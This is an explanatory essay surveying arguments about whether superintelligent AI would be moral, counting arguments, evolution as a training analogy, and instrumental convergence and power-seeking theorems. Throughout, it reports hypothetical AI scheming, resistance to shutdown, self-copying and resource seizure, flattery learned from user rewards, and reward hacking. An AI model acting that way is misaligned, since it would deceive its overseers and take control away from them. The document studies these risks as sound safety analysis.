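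Petersen also questions Bostrom's use of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In a version he borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and she will know every detail of their plan. This is a good objection to the claim that Parfit's man could be an excellent planner, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maker, whose goal doesn't change from day to day.

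Petersen's argument is weakest where he extends it to other people's goals. He starts from the fact that software can copy itself, which makes it unclear where one agent ends and another begins. Bostrom suggests it may be better to count such agents by their shared purposes. But a paperclip maker would treat its copies as part of itself because they also want paperclips, and that reason wouldn't extend to most humans. It could know exactly what its designers intended without sharing their aims. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to maximise suffering.

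Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent. He also accepts that the argument may not cover simple goals, such as making as many objects as possible with an exact alloy, shape and size. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he calls the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold".

The later paper discusses Bostrom's example of an agent whose final goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent's beliefs about the contents would change as it learned more, but its final goal would stay the same. In the meantime it would have little reason to hurt anyone, since those values probably rule that out. An agent that is unsure what its goal requires may therefore be careful, but this depends on someone having put decent values in the envelope. Petersen also warns of what he calls "thinkful wishing", in which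 an agent that can adjust its goals changes them to whatever is easy to achieve. People do this when they decide that something they can't get probably isn't worth having.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts from how people become intelligent in the first place. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Humans owe much of their general intelligence to learning from others and working with them.
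2. To do this well, an agent must understand other people's aims and give them some weight.
3. Ethical conduct depends on the same abilities.
4. So a machine with high general intelligence could well be sensitive to ethical considerations too, and removing that sensitivity might seriously damage its other abilities.

Much of the evidence comes from small children. An infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never gain the experience needed to learn whom to trust. By their second year, children try to help a stranger struggling with a task, even without being offered a reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton also reports that a two-year-old solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age when each works alone. The large gap that develops later comes from the human ability to work together and share knowledge.

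Railton also draws evidence from people who lack moral concern. Research suggests that psychopaths have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

Railton polled students about runaway trolleys to show that moral judgement draws on a general understanding of people. About 80 percent would pull a switch to divert a trolley from five workers towards one, but about 75 percent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. When the only way to save the five was to beckon a man onto the track from a distance, 60 to 70 percent still said no, so reluctance to use physical force doesn't seem to fully explain the answers. Most students also said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning the man, but that pulling the switch would make no difference to their trust. Railton suspects that they were asking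 themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. These were informal classroom polls, and Railton treats them as suggestive only.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that understanding morality is different from caring about it. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, which is compatible with intelligence bringing skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might correctly answer every question about what it ought to do, but those answers would give it no reason to stop making paperclips.

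The example of a con artist, who understands people very well, is a good reply to the claim that a machine needs to understand people in order to be intelligent. But Railton's idea of ethical sensitivity includes responding appropriately to other people's interests, so the dispute is about whether a very capable learner must also give those interests weight. Railton argues that a manipulative person can exploit a community that shares knowledge, but that building and sustaining one takes more than manipulation.

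It is plausible that more intelligent agents would recognise what is right and act on it if they need each other, as humans do, but less so for a superintelligence that could work with copies of itself. Railton writes that humans would be more valuable to such machines as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that the machines should be able to recognise this, especially if they have grown up socially. But a machine that treats people well only because they are useful would have no reason to continue once they stopped being useful.

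Dung notes that Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If a superintelligence were very likely, but not certain, to be moral, the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but it would no longer be much of a reason to worry.

Dung also faces the objection that people do revise their final goals. He suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems too narrow, since most parents want their children to be happy for the children's sake. He also suggests that machines may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward, and a system can become extremely good at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some programs trained to play video games have learned to go in circles forever because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system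 could learn the full range of real-world skills in this way, whatever the reward. If it couldn't, intelligence would put some limits on goals, as Railton suspects.

### If there are moral facts

The most ambitious argument tries to close the gap between understanding morality and caring about it. It uses two ideas from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. The argument has three premises:

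1. Moral realism is true.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral truths.
3. Motivational internalism is true.
4. So a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for a strong version of these premises, in which the agent does what it judges right. He doubts that it is true, but accepts that if it were, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail, because an AI built to make paperclips would see that its goal was wrong and abandon it.

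Each premise has serious support among philosophers. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 percent towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18 percent favoured internalism and 44.80 percent favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right and feel no pull towards it. The argument needs both realism and internalism, so at most about 41 percent of metaethicists could accept it. The true share is probably much lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The survey had no question about the premise that moral truths are knowable, but Dung says few philosophers now reject it on sceptical grounds.

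*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on LessWrong, argues for the weaker conclusion that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. Its reasons are that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including about morality, and that moral beliefs influence goals. A commenter objects that a series of tendencies doesn't make the conclusion likely unless each tendency is strong. If three independent steps each had an 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time.

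The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in 2023. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true and puts its probability at close to 50 percent. He is about 85 percent confident in moral realism. He argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which no one can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral truths too. He gives little weight to the fact that people can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker, because they can also imagine a brilliant mind that rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

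He also answers Bostrom's point that a strong enough desire could override an agent's moral beliefs. Humans have reasoned their way out of some of the desires evolution gave them, and he expects a superintelligence to be better at this. Even so, he puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog is right that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves little about what superintelligences would be like. The comparison of morality with mathematics and evolution is weaker, because an agent that was mistaken about either of those would make wrong predictions, as a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 would. But a consistently cruel agent could predict everything correctly, including how much its victims will suffer.

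The premise about motivation also has problems. Dung points out that many internalists claim only that a moral judgement motivates people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. Many internalists also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one, as they do for the gambler who stays at the table.

Dung then argues that even the strongest form of internalism doesn't guarantee a moral superintelligence. An amoralist understands morality very well but doesn't care about it, like a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that amoralists could exist. They say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, and means by "wrong" only something like "what other people call wrong". They would say the same about a superintelligence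 that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

Someone who thinks that intelligence guarantees goodness therefore has to show that learning the moral facts would produce a motive strong enough to override whatever the agent already wants. A definition of moral judgement cannot establish this. If internalism is only a definition, they can no longer assume that a superintelligence would make sincere moral judgements just because it was intelligent. Müller and Cannon similarly need a reason to think that reflection would lead an agent towards better goals, and Häggström suspects that they are tacitly relying on moral realism.

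Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept moral realism and even strong internalism, but they must deny that high intelligence always brings sincere moral judgement with an overriding motive to act on it. If they accept that claim, they must give up the thesis, at least for superintelligence.

Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goals as a moving point that eventually comes to rest. The point could stop almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but only at the correct morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of resting places, some good for people and others terrible. Designers would then still have to work on an AI's goals, because the AI would need to start near a good resting place.

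### When the right thing is bad for humans

A superintelligence that did what was right might still be a disaster for people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not advocate it. They suggest a superintelligence might reach this conclusion, possibly without harming anyone.

Häggström discusses a more detailed case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A moral superintelligence would then turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so doing the right thing would mean killing everyone and turning our matter into hedonium.

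Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The machine would still have about a hundred billion galaxies to convert, so sparing one would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure. But designers could arrange this only if they could give the machine values that differed slightly from the correct ones. They couldn't do that if every superintelligence inevitably followed the correct morality.

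*Against Coercion* (2026) accepts this consequence, arguing that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will follow objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Its values would then differ from ours wherever ours were mistaken. Dung suggests that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Most people who hope that a superintelligence would be good presumably assume that the correct morality would have it leave humans alive and free, but neither moral realism nor internalism implies this.

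## If any goal is possible, which goals are likely?

Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but predicting which goals it will have requires knowing how developers and training produce them. Similarly, parents can give a baby almost any name, but some names are much more common than others, and predicting them requires knowing how parents choose.

### Three claims under one name

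People use the word "orthogonality" for the claim that almost any goal is possible, for the forecast that real AI systems are likely to have harmful goals, and for a much stronger claim, that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. If this last claim were true, an AI's goal would effectively be a random draw from an enormous range, and would almost certainly be bad for people.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue only about which goals are possible, which doesn't show that goals are random. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because of the word "orthogonal". Statisticians often use it for variables that are uncorrelated, so "intelligence and goals are orthogonal" sounds like a finding that the two are unrelated. Armstrong's fallback claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals, is also ambiguous. It could mean that very few combinations of intelligence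 and goals are impossible, which he argues, or that a superintelligence is about as likely to have one goal as another, which he doesn't argue. Bostrom expects simple goals to be easier to build than human-like ones, which would make some goals likelier than others.

Which goals are likely also depends on what developers want, and hardly any of them want to wipe out humanity. If safe goals are about as easy to build as other goals, most AI systems will have safe ones, even if many harmful goals are possible. Developers' good intentions will matter less if safe goals are much harder to build. Pessimists therefore need to argue that developers will fail to give AI systems the goals they intend.

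### Counting the goals

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make one such argument on a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that someone has trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would produce a red barn in training, and each could lead to something different elsewhere. More generally:

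1. Many different goals would make an AI perform well in training.
2. Few of them are the goal its developers intended.
3. So, without a special reason to expect the intended goal, the AI will probably end up with another.

MIRI adds that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and compares them to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Not knowing a superintelligence's goals doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as not knowing whether a lottery ticket will win doesn't give it a 50% chance of winning.

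Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the counting argument, which concerns scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. According to this argument, a non-scheming AI needs a fairly specific goal to behave well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that would do well in training.

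Belrose and Pope reply by applying the same reasoning to arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the roughly 100 million possible additions of four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer every addition while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get most of the other additions wrong. The network still learned to add numbers it had not seen before, although counting would lead us to expect that it had only memorised its 992 answers.

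Networks can also reach bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Larger networks can represent more bad solutions, yet they usually do better on new examples. Training evidently does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training examples.

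Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice and lotteries because people design them to behave that way. Elsewhere, the answer can depend on how someone describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and you draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

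The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose a robot learns to put rubbish in bins by practising indoors, on weekdays, in a building where every bin is green. At least five goals would fit everything it did there. The table gives the probability of each under three invented sets of weights.

| Goal | All goals equally likely | Odd exceptions less likely | Colours also easier to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
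| Put rubbish in bins (intended) | 20% | 42% | 19% |
| Put rubbish in anything green | 20% | 42% | 74% |
| Use bins on weekdays and postboxes at weekends | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Use bins indoors and ponds outdoors | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Use bins until 2040 and then bathtubs | 20% | 5% | 2% |

In the middle column, each goal with an odd exception is an eighth as likely as the intended one. The last column also makes "anything green" four times as likely as the intended goal, in case colours are easier to learn than bins. If the trainers paint a few bins blue, "anything green" no longer fits. The intended goal's probability then rises to 25% in the first column and 73% in the other two.

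A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gives a real case like this. Researchers trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix the problem, even though countless stranger goals still fitted the training data.

Other commenters accept that some goals deserve more weight than others but think the argument survives. The simplest goal that fits the training need not be the one the developers want, as with the green bins. Moving the coin also shows only whether an agent wants the coin or wants to go right. It would not expose a very capable agent that wanted something else entirely and fetched the coin so that its developers would trust it. For such an agent, almost any goal fits the training, a problem that does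 not arise for a network learning to add. This is the best version of the counting argument, but it assumes an AI that can already plan in this way.

The LessWrong post replies to a similar point with an example from biology. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something cleverer than a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet it was not hard for natural selection to produce clever animals with legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us, so the post treats counting possibilities as weak evidence and recommends using knowledge of the process instead wherever possible.

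Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are more dismissive. They give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Perhaps most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. We have good reason not to count a coworker's possible motives, because we have long experience of what people are like, but we have no experience of superintelligent machines.

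Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI must have a goal inside it that could be counted. They think a trained network mostly learns habits suited to different situations, and that describing its goal is a way of summarising its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a program trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. A longer search would find plans that the program wrongly scored well, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but it would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a fair warning against assuming that every system has a single goal. But as MIRI points out, companies are trying to build systems that pursue long tasks and find ways around obstacles, and such a system could be dangerous wherever its goal was stored.

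Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticism of the counting argument cannot support such a low figure, because refuting an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. The figure also depends on claims about what networks learn easily, which Belrose and Pope only sketch.

### Evolution as a training process

Pessimists also point to human evolution, which selected for one thing and produced minds that wanted others. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an organism and its relatives pass on the genes they share. Humans ended up wanting sex, sweet food and company, which used to go with having more descendants, rather than wanting fitness for its own sake. When contraception became available, many people used it. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky notes that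 nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the book's supplement, explains how this happens. A squirrel could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but that would take a brain that understood winter. Squirrels had to survive long before such a brain could evolve, so they evolved an urge to hoard nuts instead. Similarly, it was easier for natural selection to make sugar pleasant than to give our ancestors a concept of nutrition, and this worked well until people became clever enough to invent junk food.

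Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, because it too reinforces whatever improves performance soonest. They suggest this is why some AI assistants flatter people. Users reward answers they like, so a system can learn to please users instead of helping them. MIRI adds that natural selection optimized for a very exact and simple target and still didn't produce minds that aimed at it.

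Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about how much people care about their genes. They asked whether respondents would pay $1 to have a million of next year's babies around the world each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. In terms of genetic fitness, that is like having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 people, 48.9 percent said no, and at a price of $10,000 only 30 percent said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the results too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing".

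Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author, thinks the comparison is a mistake (*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, 2023). Because brains learn throughout life, he argues, someone who grows up today is a new system trained in a different environment, rather than one trained in our ancestors' world and deployed in the modern one, as the argument assumes. So the difference between ancient and modern behaviour is little evidence of what happens when one trained AI meets a new situation.

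Barnett and colleagues add that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like how a person learns than like natural selection. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

These are good reasons not to use contraception to estimate how often AI training will go wrong, but the example is still relevant. Evolution supplied the rewards that people learn from, such as the pleasure of sugar, and those rewards led people away from fitness when their surroundings changed. Developers also supply rewards that only roughly match what they want, as the flattery shows. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects more broadly that Pope's standard would rule out almost every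 historical comparison, since the causes are never exactly the same.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success in terms of genetic fitness, and that we know of no earlier species that became too clever to reproduce and died out. This is a fair point about results so far, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that gives its makers what they want for a long time without wanting it itself, and humans may be an example.

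### Strange motives that may be safe

Suppose that AI systems do end up with motives that people would find alien. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, asks whether this would be enough for disaster. He reconstructs the book's argument from three premises:

1. Current methods produce AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world with almost nothing in it that humans value.
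3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.

Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. But a language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are early in its training, so developers can try to make it care about them directly. When AI systems have deceived people or resisted being shut down in tests, it was mostly for reasons that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He also complains that pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view without counting good behaviour against it.

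Still, he thinks it quite plausible that AI motives are strange. His main reply is that an AI needs exactly the right goals only if people let it reshape the whole future. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as lying or resisting shutdown. An AI could do this reliably without wanting the same future we do.

Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats. Altered pictures that would fool no human can fool the software, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats the way we do, but it still gets most new pictures right. He then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference matters only if the AI meets one of those cases and then does something catastrophic.

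This exposes a gap in the argument, since an imperfect motive is not necessarily a deadly one. But the comparison with cats is also weak, because a picture classifier does not look for pictures that will fool it, while an AI that must make money without lying has a reason to look for profitable tricks that don't quite count as lying. A more capable AI will find more of these tricks. Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, where people can still restrict the opportunities to do harm, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of AI smarter than humans.

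### Minds that evolved with values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, rejects the idea that intelligence and values are separate. A living thing must keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given animals inner preferences that stop some harmful behavior before it kills them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen thinks that all values began with the distinction between what keeps an organism alive and what threatens it.

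Language models have no such history. In Heylighen's view, they have no drive to survive or to dominate anyone, and they get their goals from users' prompts. But they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. Without values, he argues, any intelligence would run into the frame problem, which is that the real world offers too many possible actions, with too many possible effects, for any computer to evaluate. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

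The evolutionary part of this argument explains why living things care about staying alive, but it does not apply to designed systems. Heylighen himself describes language models as remarkably intelligent although they have no goals of their own. A system that gets its goals from prompts can use the same skill to help a doctor or a poisoner unless training has taught it to refuse one of them, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

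The frame problem does affect designed systems, because any machine that acts in the real world has to ignore nearly everything in it. But a machine could recognize what is relevant without having kind goals, just as a burglar looks at the same parts of a door as a locksmith. To be dangerous, it would only need better plans than ours, not the best possible ones.

Heylighen's argument is more convincing as a forecast about language models. A model trained on human writing probably starts much closer to human values than a random draw from all possible goals would. Even so, he thinks developers have to ensure that models apply the ethical values they have learned. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating, whatever values it absorbed from its training text.

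## How could an agent that wishes nobody ill do great harm?

An agent can be dangerous even if its goal is neither cruel nor strange. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied the idea to a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so it would resist. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although it wishes nobody harm.

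Bostrom named the general pattern instrumental convergence in 2012. He argued that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### From any goal to the same means

Bostrom lists five such instrumental goals. The table derives each of them from two final goals that have nothing else in common.

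| Instrumental goal | If the agent wants decimals of pi | If the agent wants to cure malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Once it is off, it calculates no more decimals | Once it is off, it cures nobody else |
| Keeping its final goal | A later self that preferred chess would stop calculating | A later self that preferred chess would abandon the patients |
| Thinking better | A faster method gives more decimals every day from then on | A better theory of the disease helps every later patient |
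| Better technology | Efficient chips give more decimals for the same electricity | Cheaper drugs cure more people for the same money |
| More resources | More chips and electricity give more decimals | More laboratories and nurses cure more people |

Neither agent values survival, knowledge or wealth for its own sake. Bostrom therefore dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an urge that an agent might resist through willpower. A good planner arrives at these instrumental goals by reasoning, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to arrive at them. The same reasoning leads an agent to protect a bad final goal from moral correction.

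Omohundro doubts that programmers could prevent such behaviour just by forbidding it. For example, if they gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the improved calculations.

The malaria agent would not seize a hospital's electricity to run its laboratory, because patients would die. The pi agent would consider only the electricity it would gain, not the patients. The same instrumental goal is therefore much more dangerous in an agent that gives no weight to people.

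Bostrom allows for many exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to improve its own thinking. The larva of the sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Learning to use a new technology may take more effort than it saves, and rivals may already hold all the resources within reach. The steps in the table also rely on the fact that both goals extend into the future and that, for both, more is always better.

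### One door to shutdown, another to three rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot must choose between two doors. If it takes the first, a technician will switch it off for good. The second leads to a kitchen, a library and a greenhouse, and the robot can stay in whichever one it chooses.

Nobody knows what the robot wants, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the outcomes lie behind the second door, so the best one is there three times in four. With *n* rooms behind that door, the figure would be *n*/(*n* + 1), so a robot with 99 rooms there would prefer the second door 99 times in 100.

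The robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear it. Shutdown is the best outcome as often as the kitchen is, but a robot that decides against the kitchen can still go to the library, while one that the technician has switched off has no other options.

The 75 percent figure depends on how the values arise. In the table below, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, which is 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

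| How the robot's values arise | Chance that it prefers the second door |
|---|---|
| All four outcomes get independent values | 75% |
| Its trainers make shutdown attractive, with a value from 0 to 2 | 37.5% |
| Its training rewards work, so shutdown has a value from 0 to 0.5 | 96.9% |
| It doesn't care which room it is in, so the rooms share one value | 50% |
| It can't choose its room, and someone else picks one at random | 50% |

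In the second row, shutdown has a value above 1 half the time and beats every room. The other half of the time, its value is drawn from the same range as the rooms' values and is the highest one time in four, so shutdown is best in 62.5 percent of cases. In the last row, the robot can't choose among the three rooms, so it compares shutdown with their average, which is as likely to be below shutdown's value as above it. Having three possible rooms therefore makes no difference.

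### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states, actions, and the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

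Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the outcomes, so they don't have to assume that rewards come from a particular distribution. Suppose the four outcomes in the robot example are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so in the other 18 the robot does best by taking the second door. In the paper, a tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one you start with, at least as many of its shuffled versions produce the tendency as produce the opposite one. This is a weaker guarantee than the 75 percent in the robot example, since an even split would satisfy it.

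The main theorem is about where an agent ends up if it maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Roughly, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set, most reward functions favour the larger set. So the agent tends not to stay forever in a given state if there are others it could stay in. It can't leave shutdown the way it can leave a kitchen, so under most reward functions it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

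Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player at once if the player goes left, while other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as the reward it could expect to get from there, averaged over many possible goals:

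POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The first factor puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. If rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the robot has a power of 0.75 once it is through the second door, and 0.5 when it is off.

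Gaining power is not always the best way to reach a goal. An appendix to the paper describes a small world in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The theorem applies only to worlds with a finite number of states, and only to agents that choose perfectly and can see which state they are in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely choose perfectly and that most real tasks hide some of the relevant facts. They also give every shuffled reward function equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones, as in the second row of the table above. They do not show when an agent that gains power takes it from others, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

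*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, stresses that whether the argument applies to a system depends on what happens inside it. A commenter points out that nobody worries about rocks seizing power, because rocks have no goals that power would serve. The theorem is about what would be best for an agent with a given reward function, but a trained system may have learned to do something else.

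### Having power and pursuing it

Becoming a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to attack the inference in Bostrom's thesis, because something may be useful to have but not worth the time and risk of pursuing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes a similar distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them.

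A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire wealth or technology much more easily than a person could. Gallow answers that the drawbacks of acquiring them depend on what an agent wants, so we can't assume they are small without knowing its desires. This is correct, since an agent might hate trading shares. But nearly any goal gives an agent reason to save time and energy and to avoid failure, and greater ability helps with all three. Few people try to become billionaires, but nearly everyone who won a lottery would collect the money, because doing so takes little effort.

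Gallow then tests the thesis directly by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the actions are. This is also why the robot's chance falls to 50 percent when someone else picks its room. Gallow does find three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are certain. An uncertain action is worth an average of several outcomes, and an average is less often the very best option.
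- In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.
- Sia is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later, as the robot does.

Gallow considers these biases weak support for predictions of catastrophe. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. A bias towards later choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it and gives it the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will probably play.

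This is a strong objection to anyone who treats a superintelligence's goal as a random draw, because a random draw does not lead to the conclusion they want. It is less clear how far the objection applies to AI that companies would build. Sia's random desires give every complete way the world might go, down to which action Sia takes, a value unrelated to the others. Companies want agents that earn money or write software, and extra money and computers are useful for those goals in most situations. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow accepts that critics could object to how he spreads probability over Sia's desires, but asks which distribution they would use instead. To answer, they would need evidence about the goals that training produces.

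### More than what?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the claim that acquiring resources "promotes" almost any goal. An obvious definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, fails when doing nothing is the way to succeed. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

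Sharadin's solution is to treat every reason for an action as a reason to do it rather than some particular alternative. This can make alarming claims harmless. Whatever Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this is no reason to avoid him, because he will usually have other food.

The same applies to an AI's reasons to acquire resources:

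- Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none. This is true but not alarming, because agents will rarely face only those two options.
- If almost any agent had a reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate amounts, that would be alarming. But it is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

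Sharadin remarks that, if the first comparison were the whole problem, we could prevent the danger by giving every superintelligence a basic income. Some goals, such as being middle class, are even easier to achieve with less.

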